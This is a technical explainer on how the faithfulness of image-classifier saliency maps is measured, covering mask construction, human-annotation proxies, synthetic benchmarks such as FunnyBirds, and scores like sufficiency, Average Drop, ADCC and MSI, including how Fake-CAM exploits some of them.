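# Measuring the faithfulness of visual explanations by feeding them back to the model

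## Saliency maps, masks and what it means for them to be faithful

An image classifier is an AI model that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "sheep" or "cow". The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and are treated as probabilities. For one photograph in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, Google's Inception network gave 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". These scores don't show which part of the photograph produced them.

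A saliency map is an attempt to show which parts of an image mattered to a model's prediction. It gives every pixel or region a score for how much it mattered, and software usually displays the scores as a coloured overlay, or heatmap. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) begin with a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, had detected a cow. Their map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. They suspect that the training photographs contained few black sheep, a fault that a developer would want to know about.

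A mask is a selection of pixels or regions. Some methods produce a mask directly. For others, the evaluator makes one from a saliency map by keeping the top-scoring part, say the highest tenth of the pixels, so each cut-off gives a different mask. This conversion can miss the best mask of a given size. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the best mask need not be the top of any step-by-step ranking, because some regions matter only in combination with others.

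### Where the maps come from

The oldest of the common methods uses gradients to compute how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed how to do this with a single backward pass through the network. The resulting maps tend to be noisy. They also have a conceptual weakness, which Fong and Vedaldi (2017) describe in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the same for every image and cannot show what mattered in a particular one. They think deep networks reduce this problem but don't remove it.

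Class activation maps start further inside a convolutional network, from its feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image certain visual patterns occur. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name, which computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it into one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. For the networks in that paper, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM maps separate a cat from a dog in the same picture quite well, but they are too coarse to show that the network recognized a tiger cat by its stripes.

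Attention methods apply to vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute weights for how much each patch draws on the others. The simplest attention map shows the weights that link the patches to the network's final summary of the image. A variant called attention rollout combines the weights of all layers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) stresses that these maps do not depend on the class being explained, and that a high attention weight does not necessarily indicate importance.

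Random masking needs no access to the network's interior. RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the class probability each time. A pixel's score is the average probability over the trials that left it visible. Other methods search for a good mask. Fong and Vedaldi look for the smallest region whose deletion makes the class score drop sharply, while Gu and colleagues look for the small set of regions that best preserves it. Unlike Grad-CAM, these search methods optimise roughly the quantity that the usual tests measure, which gives them an advantage in comparisons.

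### Faithful, or only convincing

All of these methods produce pictures, which can be convincing even when they misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used for its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, regardless of what the model did. The paper is about language models, but the same distinction applies to images. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity", and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the two words as synonyms.

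Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds reasonable but has little to do with how the model arrived at the forecast. Poolpol and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medical imaging, where a heatmap may line up with a lesion even though altering the lesion hardly changes the model's output.

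A heatmap can look absurd and still be faithful to the model, and such a heatmap is often more useful than a plausible but unfaithful one. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier that recognised horses very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. In certain pictures, its heatmaps for "horse" concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and no one had noticed. Two tests confirmed that the classifier relied on it. Cutting the tag out sharply weakened the classifier's support for "horse" but hardly affected a neural network run on the same pictures. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

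*Why Should I Trust You?* deliberately creates a similar case by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 said they trusted the model after seeing ten of its predictions, and 3 did after also seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

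A faithful map of a bad model may well highlight the background, and anyone who grades maps by whether they land on the animal will mark it down. Grading maps against boxes drawn by human annotators has the same problem. Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Poolpol and colleagues used a breast MRI classifier that chose among three answers and was right on only 57 percent of its test scans. They argue that this does not excuse an unfaithful map, because faithfulness concerns the model as it is, not the task it was meant to perform. Wrong predictions also have causes in the image, and those are often the ones a developer most needs to find.

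### Why there is no answer key

A classifier can in principle be checked by comparing its output with the correct label, but saliency maps have no correct labels. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a true test would require the real importance of every pixel, which is what the maps are supposed to estimate. Jacovi and Goldberg say much the same about human judges, since people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation.

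Inspecting a saliency map by eye is a poor substitute for measuring its faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues included edge detection among the methods they compared. Edge detection traces the outlines in a photograph without using a classifier, yet its output looks much like several kinds of saliency map.

In a few cases, researchers do know which features a model used. *Why Should I Trust You?* includes a test on product reviews with models so simple that each prediction could draw on at most ten known words, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. This is good evidence about LIME on small text models, but it is much less clear how far it extends to deep image networks. Tomsett and colleagues tried to construct images with known saliency maps, could do so only for very simple models, and concluded that the results did not predict what happened with more complex ones.

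A complete answer key may also be impossible. A score per pixel makes most sense if each part of the image contributes separately to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind heatmap explanations and decline to endorse it; deep networks combine features in ways that often violate it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add that a mask can mean either that the prediction depends on the selected pixels or that those pixels are enough to support it. In a photograph with two cows, a mask that selects one cow may fit only the second reading, because either cow may be enough for "cow" and removing just one may change nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, and that an evaluator has to decide which reading suits the use.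 This seems right, and it means that a paper reporting a "faithfulness score" without stating the reading has left out part of the result.

We can still treat the explanation as a prediction about the model's behaviour and check it. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a picture that a network had labelled "chocolate sauce". They had expected their mask to pick out the jar of sauce, but it picked out a spoon. They obscured each object in turn, and hiding the spoon lowered the class score more than hiding the jar. The training photographs for that class apparently contain more spoons than jars. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this kind of reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which removes one circumstance, holds the rest constant, and checks whether the effect disappears. The outcome is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation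 of a complex model will ever be perfectly faithful, and they would rather ask whether one is faithful enough for a given use.

### Building the altered image

To run such a check, an evaluator needs a new image that keeps some of the original and replaces the rest. The construction is nearly always the same:

new image = mask × original + (1 − mask) × fill

The multiplication works pixel by pixel. The mask is 1 where the original pixel stays and 0 where the fill replaces it. The fill can be an image such as solid black, the mean colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the fill has brightness 120, a mask value of 1 gives 200 and 0 gives 120. Soft masks also allow values in between, such as 0.25, which gives 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. Fong and Vedaldi wrote the formula this way in 2017 for constant colours and random noise, and Gu and colleagues use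 it in 2026 with a general "baseline image" as the fill.

The formula combines the original image and its explanation into an explanation-derived input, on which a model makes a new prediction. A mask that selects the black sheep produces a picture of that sheep alone. The probability of "cow" should stay high on this picture if the sheep was enough to support the prediction. Swapping 0 and 1 in the mask produces the flock without the black sheep, and the probability should fall if the prediction depended on that sheep.

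The formula is simple, but it leaves four decisions to the user. One is which pixels to select, including the size of the unit and the cut-off. Tomsett and colleagues altered single pixels in images 32 pixels wide, whereas Gu and colleagues divided each photograph into about 64 regions. Another is the fill, which can change the ranking of explanation methods.

The evaluator must also choose which model receives the new image. The obvious choice is the unchanged classifier that the map is supposed to explain. Some tests instead use a copy trained further on masked images, or a different network. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* that retraining tests alter the model they are meant to explain.

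The evaluator must also choose which output to score. It could be the probability of the class the model originally predicted, or of the correct class, which is different whenever the model was wrong. It could also be the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. In many classifiers the probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of "cow" can fall just because the score for "sheep" has risen. Shanklin and colleagues keep the class fixed at the original prediction when they score altered images. This is a sensible default, because otherwise the probability would not appear to drop when a model switched confidently from "cow" to "sheep".

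A classifier is trained mostly on ordinary photographs, and its behaviour on very different images is hard to predict. Masking produces such images, for example a meadow with a flat grey hole in it or a single sheep on a black background. The difference between these altered images and the training images is called distribution shift. It matters because a removal test is supposed to change only the evidence in the removed pixels, but the fill also makes the image less like the training images. If the probability of "cow" drops once the black sheep is gone, the sheep may have been the evidence, or the network may be reacting to the hole.

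## Testing the model directly or comparing the map with human annotations

An evaluator can check a saliency map with or without running the explained model again. In a direct test, the evaluator uses the map to build new inputs, gives them to the model and records how its output changes. A proxy measure instead compares the map with a substitute for the model's response, usually a person's view of which part of the picture matters, but sometimes another model's prediction.

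### The common proxies

The pointing game needs photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object. The evaluator takes the map for one class, say "dog", finds the pixel with the highest score and checks whether it lies inside a box drawn around a dog. The map scores a hit if it does and a miss if it doesn't.

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The evaluator calculates the hit rate for each class and averages the results. A method that hits 45 of 50 dogs and 30 of 50 chairs scores 90 percent and 60 percent, or 75 percent overall. Petsiuk and colleagues reported 87 percent for RISE on PASCAL VOC and 51 percent on MSCOCO, another collection of everyday photographs, using networks of the same design. Small objects are harder to hit than large ones, so scores from different collections are not comparable.

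Because the pointing game uses only one pixel, many papers add a measure of overlap. For a saliency map, this can be the share of all saliency that falls inside the annotated region, known as relevance mass accuracy. If the scores in a map add up to 200 and those inside a tumour add up to 30, the accuracy is 15 percent. For a mask, the usual choice is intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels in both the mask and the annotation by the number in either. A mask of 100 pixels that shares 50 with an annotation of 200 scores 50/250, or 0.2. The annotation may be a box or a segmentation, which follows the object's outline. Boxes are quicker to draw but nearly always include some background.

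Gaze similarity compares the saliency map with a record of where people looked, instead of with a box. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used eye-tracking data for 144 photographs. In one task, people named the object as quickly as they could, and in another they typed an explanation of why the picture belonged to its class. Liu and colleagues blurred the points where people's eyes rested to make a smooth attention map, then compared it with the saliency map using two measures. The Pearson correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall in the same places, and the root mean square error measures how far apart their values are.

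Evaluators can also ask people to rate explanations. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, covering about 21,000 explanations. Five annotators answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale, including whether it was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves.

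### Why agreement with people is weaker evidence

Comparing a faithful map with human annotations lowers its score whenever the model relied on the background, as with the snow behind the wolves. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" because of the road. Most of the saliency in a faithful map then lies outside the box around the car, so the map scores poorly on overlap and probably misses in the pointing game.

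The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a map for the same prediction highlights the car, it scores well even though the classifier ignored the car. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias, in which we see the map highlight the object, conclude that the network used the object, and accept the map as correct. Boxes make this check systematic but don't remove the bias, because calculating a map's overlap with a box doesn't involve the classifier. A program that just outlined cars would get excellent scores as an "explanation" of any car classifier.

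Other human standards have the same weakness. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) mentions SmoothGrad, which was presented as an improvement on plain gradients because its maps are less noisy and easier to read. But nobody had shown that a faithful map should be smooth. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement with human judgment supports only plausibility. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection to datasets with "ground-truth" explanations written or drawn by people. These explanations record how people understand an example, but the model may process it differently.

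The practical difference between the two tests varies. Liu and colleagues tested human attention maps directly on two image classifiers, as if they were saliency maps. The human maps did worse than Grad-CAM maps, which suggests that the classifiers used different features from the ones people looked at. They then fitted a variant of Grad-CAM to resemble human gaze. Its correlation with gaze from the explanation task rose above 0.7, but its faithfulness scores fell slightly in most comparisons.

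The result was different for object detectors, which find and label every object in a scene. On driving photographs, human attention maps mostly did better in direct tests than existing saliency methods, and fitting maps to gaze improved both plausibility and faithfulness in most cases. So human attention can be a good guide to what a model uses, but we know this for these detectors only because Liu and colleagues also tested the models directly. Even for the detectors, the image-by-image correlation between a map's similarity to gaze and its score in a direct test never exceeded 0.18.

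Human ratings are no better as a measure of faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the ratings they collected with several perturbation-based faithfulness scores and found no correlation stronger than about 0.11. With so many ratings, a correlation of this size is statistically significant, but it means that the faithfulness score accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in the ratings. They also trained a network to predict the ratings and used it to steer RISE. When they used only the predicted ratings, without the classifier's probabilities, the maps began to highlight invented regions and leave out others.

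### Better overlap with tumours in brain scans

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a proxy can improve clearly while results on direct tests do not. It examines explanation regularization, in which developers add a term about the model's explanations to its training objective. The researchers trained two versions of a ResNet-50 classifier to distinguish three types of brain tumour. The baseline learned from the labels alone. The other version was also trained with a term called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, which rewards the network when its maps follow changes to the image. If a scan is flipped, for example, its Grad-CAM map should flip too, and should match the flipped original map better than it matches maps of other scans. The training objective did not use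 the tumours' outlines.

Akter and colleagues used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so slices from one patient never appeared in both training and test data. They measured localization with the pointing game and relevance mass accuracy. They measured faithfulness with insertion and deletion, which track the class probability as pixels are restored or removed in order of saliency, and with IROF, which removes whole regions.

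| Measure | Baseline | With regularization | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Both localization scores rose for all three tumour types, but the faithfulness results were mixed. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Results were also mixed within a single tumour type. For meningiomas, insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90 while deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41.

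The overall differences in insertion and deletion are about 0.05, and the scores varied by more than that between patient groups, so the results are not evidence that regularization made the maps less faithful. The study also covers only one dataset, one network design, one explanation method and one random seed. It does support the narrower claim in its title, because anyone who had reported only the first three rows might have claimed that the explanations had improved.

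More saliency on the tumour does not necessarily mean that the classifier relies more on the tumour. A classifier can use the tumour and its surroundings together, so a map that covers the tumour better may still miss part of the evidence. Regularization also changes both the network and its maps. Greater overlap could mean that the network now uses the tumour more, or only that Grad-CAM now highlights a different region, and the localization scores would be the same in both cases.

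Wallis and Buvat (2022), cited by Akter and colleagues, showed that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slices. For pituitary tumours, both networks were correct more than 94 percent of the time, but the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in only 7 percent of cases for the baseline and 13 percent with regularization. The networks may have recognised the surrounding anatomy, in which case the maps correctly highlighted it, or they may have used the tumour and the maps failed to show it. Measuring overlap with the radiologists' outlines cannot distinguish between these explanations.

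### What the proxies can tell us

A hospital may want to know whether its classifier uses the same parts of an image that a radiologist would. Overlap between the map and the lesion is a sensible measure of this if other tests have already shown that the maps are faithful. Low overlap then means that the classifier relies on other parts of the image, which may be a reason not to use it. Without those tests, low overlap could be due to either the classifier or the map.

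Ratings are also useful because they can show whether people understand an explanation, which running the model on masked images can't. An explanation that nobody can understand is not much help, however faithful it is. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore present their ratings as a complement to faithfulness scores. But reporting a good rating or a high overlap as evidence of faithfulness is a mistake.

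Overlap can be evidence of faithfulness if we know that the model used the annotated region. We rarely know this for ordinary photographs, so some researchers build their own datasets.

### Images with known evidence

A model may not use a clue just because it is useful. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the class, and expected correct maps to highlight the background. But Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on this data could classify accurately from the animal alone, from the background alone or from both. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct.

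Their own solution was to make the other clues useless. They took photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. Then they altered only the pictures with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A model that gets more than 95 percent right on new pictures must be using the alteration, because without it the expected accuracy is 50 percent. More generally, if each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

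The region that a map should highlight must also cover places where a clue could have appeared. If only "positive" pictures have a watermark in the corner, the model can recognise a "negative" one by the empty corner, and a map that highlights this corner is correct. Zhou and colleagues tested five methods with several kinds of alteration, and none consistently put nearly all its saliency in the right region. When the region covered 40 percent of the image, the best method, SHAP, put 69 percent of its saliency there on average, compared with 40 percent for a random map. Methods usually detected a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it to explain a real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. This seems a good habit, particularly when looking for hidden artefacts in medical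 images.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method, placing coloured circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the class, yet the networks still reached about 99 percent accuracy. Saliency on the background is therefore clearly an error. They also assume that a correct map should cover the whole shape, which is less clear, since a network might recognise a triangle from one corner.

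*FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, takes its ground truth from the model instead. The dataset contains computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the researchers generate the whole scene, they can remove the beak and show the background behind it. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data, so a bird without a beak is not an unusual input for the model. For these birds, they trained the model to assign equal probability to every species that matched the remaining parts.

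The test removes one part of the bird at a time and records how far the score for the correct species drops. It then adds up the saliency on each part and checks whether ranking the parts by saliency gives the same order as ranking them by score drop. If removing the beak lowers the score more than removing the tail, the beak should have more saliency. FunnyBirds therefore tests the model directly, under conditions that avoid most of the distribution shift.

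Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. The methods often found the important areas, but all were weak at showing how much each part mattered. The ranking of methods also changed from one network to another, so a result for one network doesn't establish how well a method works in general.

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They distinguish two meanings of "ground truth" that are easy to confuse: the features that determine the correct label in the data, and the features that influenced the model's prediction, which are the ones that matter for faithfulness.

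Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' results for silhouettes show that two measures can rank the same method very differently, even when the true importance of each part is known. LIME came last of six methods, with 0.29 out of 1, on a measure of how closely the distribution of saliency matched the true importance of the parts. The best methods scored only 0.38. But LIME came first, with 0.93, on a measure of how well the map separates important from unimportant areas, where chance is 0.5. The researchers explain that LIME first divides the image into segments, which helps it separate the bird from the background, but it still fails to give each part the right credit.

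All of these benchmarks use images that are simpler than the ones people care about. A method that fails on cartoon birds is suspect, but one that succeeds may still fail on brain scans. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their dataset alongside tests on natural images, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also regard synthetic tests as a complement to tests on real images.

### The inference in a direct test

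For an existing model and ordinary photographs, a direct test is usually the best evidence available. But the evaluator still has to infer, from the model's predictions on altered images, what the model used to make its prediction on the original.

That conclusion can be wrong even if the model behaves sensibly. Zhou and colleagues point out that when either of two features is enough for the prediction, as with the two cows, a test that removes features in sequence treats the first one removed as useless. Altering the image can also create evidence that was not in the original. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background a balloon, whatever the piece contains.

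Such effects can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Zheng and colleagues found that a standard removal score sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. FunnyBirds largely avoids this problem because its makers can generate the scene behind a missing beak and train the model on birds without beaks. Someone testing a finished classifier on real photographs can do neither, so they have to fill the removed region with substitute pixels.

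## Scoring one masked image

The simplest direct test needs only one altered image, which keeps or removes the highlighted part. Several scores compare the model's prediction on this image with its prediction on the original. They differ in how they express the change and in whether they account for the size of the highlighted part.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Take the flock of sheep again, and suppose that the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.80 for the whole photograph. The probability is 0.60 when the evaluator keeps only the black sheep, and 0.10 when the evaluator removes only the black sheep. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, define a score for each test:

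sufficiency = P(full input) − P(keep-only input)

comprehensiveness = P(full input) − P(removal input)

P is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input. The mask of the black sheep has a sufficiency of 0.20 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the highlighted part was enough. High comprehensiveness is good, but it can't exceed P for the full input, which is 0.80 here.

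Both scores can be negative. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident without the rest of the input, which may have been distracting. Negative comprehensiveness is a worse sign, because the model became more confident after the supposed reasons for its prediction were removed.

The scores mean little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues also scored words chosen at random, averaging over several selection sizes. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, random words had a sufficiency of 0.005, which looks almost perfect. But the model was poor at this task, and its output hardly depended on which words it received. On film reviews, which another model classified very well, random words scored 0.330 and LIME's selection 0.093. Evaluators of image explanations should likewise score random masks of the same size as the explanation's mask.

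### Fid− and Fid+

Fid− and Fid+ are versions of the same two tests that count correct labels instead of measuring probabilities. As Zheng and colleagues define them, they amount to:

Fid− = accuracy on full images − accuracy on keep-only images

Fid+ = accuracy on full images − accuracy on removal images

A good explanation has low Fid− and high Fid+. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of the full images, 80 percent of the keep-only images and 30 percent of the removal images, Fid− is 0.10 and Fid+ is 0.60. Counting correct labels loses detail, because a class whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51 is still the top prediction.

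Using the correct label can also penalize a good explanation when the model was wrong. The model predicted "cow" for a flock of sheep, so the original prediction counts as 0. If removing the black sheep changes the prediction to "sheep", the new prediction counts as 1, and the photograph contributes −1 to Fid+, even though the explanation correctly identified the cause of the mistake. Scoring agreement with the model's original prediction instead makes the photograph contribute +1. For the breast MRI classifier that Poolpol and colleagues tested, Fid+ with correct labels could never exceed 0.57, the model's accuracy.

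### Average Drop and Average Increase

Two other scores are common in papers on class activation maps. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced them along with a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradient separately at each position. Both use only the keep-only test. For one image, the drop is:

drop = max(0, P(full image) − P(keep-only image)) / P(full image)

Average Drop is the mean fall in probability over all images, as a percentage of each image's original probability, and lower is better. For the black sheep, the drop is 0.20/0.80, or 25 percent. A fall from 0.08 to 0.06 would also count as 25 percent, and any rise counts as zero. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which the keep-only probability is higher than the original, so higher is better. Each image gives only a yes or a no (the black sheep is a "no"), so the score is useful only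 over many images.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) also use a removal version, Average Drop in Deletion, in *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*. It replaces the keep-only probability with the removal probability, and a higher score is better. The black sheep scores 0.70/0.80, or 87.5 percent. The two versions can rank explanation methods very differently.

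These scores usually need no threshold, because the evaluator multiplies the photograph by the saliency map itself. Gomez and colleagues first rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The map then works as a soft mask with a black fill. The size of the mask still matters, because a map with high values almost everywhere leaves most of the photograph visible, which makes it easier for the model to repeat its prediction.

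This problem may have affected the original comparison. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Average Drop was 36.8 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6 percent for Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues took this as evidence that Grad-CAM++ was more faithful, though they noted that Grad-CAM's heatmaps generally had lower values. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower Average Drop, but Grad-CAM had the better Average Increase, 21.4 percent against 19.0 percent.

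### Fake-CAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* that these scores are easy to exploit. Their fake method, Fake-CAM, produces a map that is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map changes almost nothing, so the probability hardly changes. But the map explains nothing, because it is the same for every image, class and model.

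The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks. The table gives the results for two of the networks, in percent. Score-CAM is a real method that weights each feature map by how the class score responds when that map masks the image.

| Network and method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
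|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| VGG-16, Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 20.27 | 81.66 |
| VGG-16, Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 42.05 | 78.14 |
| ResNet-50, Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 100.00 | 0.01 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks and the best Average Increase on four. Score-CAM had a better Average Increase on ResNet-101, and both Score-CAM and, narrowly, Grad-CAM++ did better on ResNeXt-101. We would expect an Average Increase near 50 percent from a map that barely changes the image, because tiny random changes raise the probability roughly as often as they lower it.

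Poppi and colleagues propose to combine three quantities. Complexity is the average value of the map, roughly the share of the image that it keeps. Coherency measures whether the explanation method produces the same map again when it is applied to the masked image. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The third quantity is Average Drop. The combined score, ADCC, is their harmonic mean, with all three as fractions:

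ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so one very bad value is enough to make it low. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its ADCC is close to zero because its complexity is 100 percent.

ADCC fixes the obvious loophole but leaves others. Coherency rewards any method that ignores the image. A method that always highlights the same central disc, keeping 20 percent of the image, would have perfect coherency. Even with an Average Drop of 50 percent, its ADCC would be 71, far above Grad-CAM's 54 on VGG-16. The equal weighting of ADCC's three parts is a convention.

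The complexity figures are still useful on their own. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (12.8 percent against 33.0) but a higher complexity (44.0 percent against 22.2). It kept about twice as much of the image, so its lower drop is weak evidence that it highlighted the right part.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use these scores. *JAFAR* (2025) reports Average Increase and ADCC, and adds Average Gain, which divides the rise in probability by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 is a gain of 50 percent. This is a better measure than Average Increase because Fake-CAM's tiny rises would hardly count. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) leaves out both Average Drop and Average Increase, citing a flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified in 2024. This seems sensible, at least for anyone who doesn't report mask size alongside them.

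### The saliency metric

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, included size in an earlier score. They looked for the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification. In their photograph of seals, this region shows little more than part of one seal's face, with whiskers, yet the classifier is more than 90 percent confident. The smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification is much larger, because it has to cover all the evidence for seals. The right size for a mask therefore depends on whether the mask is meant to allow a confident classification or prevent one.

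Their saliency metric concerns only the first kind of region:

saliency metric = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

The evaluator draws the tightest rectangle around everything the explanation highlights, cuts it out and enlarges it to the classifier's usual input size. In the score, a is the rectangle's area as a share of the image, p is the probability of the class for the enlarged crop, and log is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. Cropping needs no fill and prevents a jagged mask edge from creating misleading patterns. But it stretches the picture, and the score measures the rectangle instead of the mask, so two highlighted dots in opposite corners count as the whole image.

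Suppose the rectangle around the black sheep covers a quarter of the photograph and p is 0.60. The score is log(0.25) − log(0.60), or about −0.88. A mask covering the whole photograph scores log(1) − log(0.80), or about 0.22, which is worse. The whole photograph does better under Average Drop, with a drop of 0 percent compared with 25 percent for the rectangle.

Above the 5 percent floor, the formula is the logarithm of a/p, so halving the area exactly offsets halving the probability. A rectangle covering 10 percent of the image with a probability of 0.24 also scores −0.88, although "cow" might no longer be the top class. Dabkowski and Gal added the floor to keep scores stable for very small areas. Without it, a crop of 0.1 percent of the image would score −2.3 even with a probability of 0.01. With it, the score is 1.6. Some floor is clearly necessary, but the choice of 5 percent means that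 narrowing a lesion's location from 5 percent of a scan to 1 percent does not in itself improve an explanation's score.

Their baselines show how much of a good score can come from size alone. On ImageNet with the GoogLeNet network, the whole image scored 1.37 on average, and a central rectangle covering half of it scored 0.65. Halving the area accounts for 0.69 of the 0.72 difference. Gradient maps scored 0.45, Dabkowski and Gal's own method 0.32, and boxes drawn by people 0.28. A new method should at least beat the central rectangle, which doesn't depend on the image's content or the model.

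### Subtracting the mask's area

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed another way to include size, called Minimality-Sufficiency Integration, or MSI. They start from two masks for the same handwritten digit. Both lead to a correct prediction in the keep-only test and get nearly the same scores from existing metrics, but one highlights much more than it needs to. MSI is meant to prefer the smaller mask:

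MSI = base score − mask area

The base score averages two differences in accuracy. For the first, the evaluator splits the map into relevant and irrelevant pixels at a threshold, then takes the accuracy with only the relevant pixels visible minus the accuracy with only the irrelevant ones visible. The second is the difference in accuracy between showing and hiding the most relevant pixels, averaged over a range of stricter cut-offs. Mask area is the share of pixels at or above the threshold.

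Fake-CAM gives a strong reason to penalize area, but the formula subtracts the whole area of the mask, not just the unnecessary part. A perfect explanation can therefore score at most 0.40 if the model uses evidence covering 60 percent of the image, but up to 0.90 if the evidence covers 10 percent. The weight on area is also fixed, so one extra percentage point of area cancels out a gain of one percentage point in accuracy. Singh and colleagues give no argument for this weight. It is adjustable in the information bottleneck, the theory from which they derive the metric.

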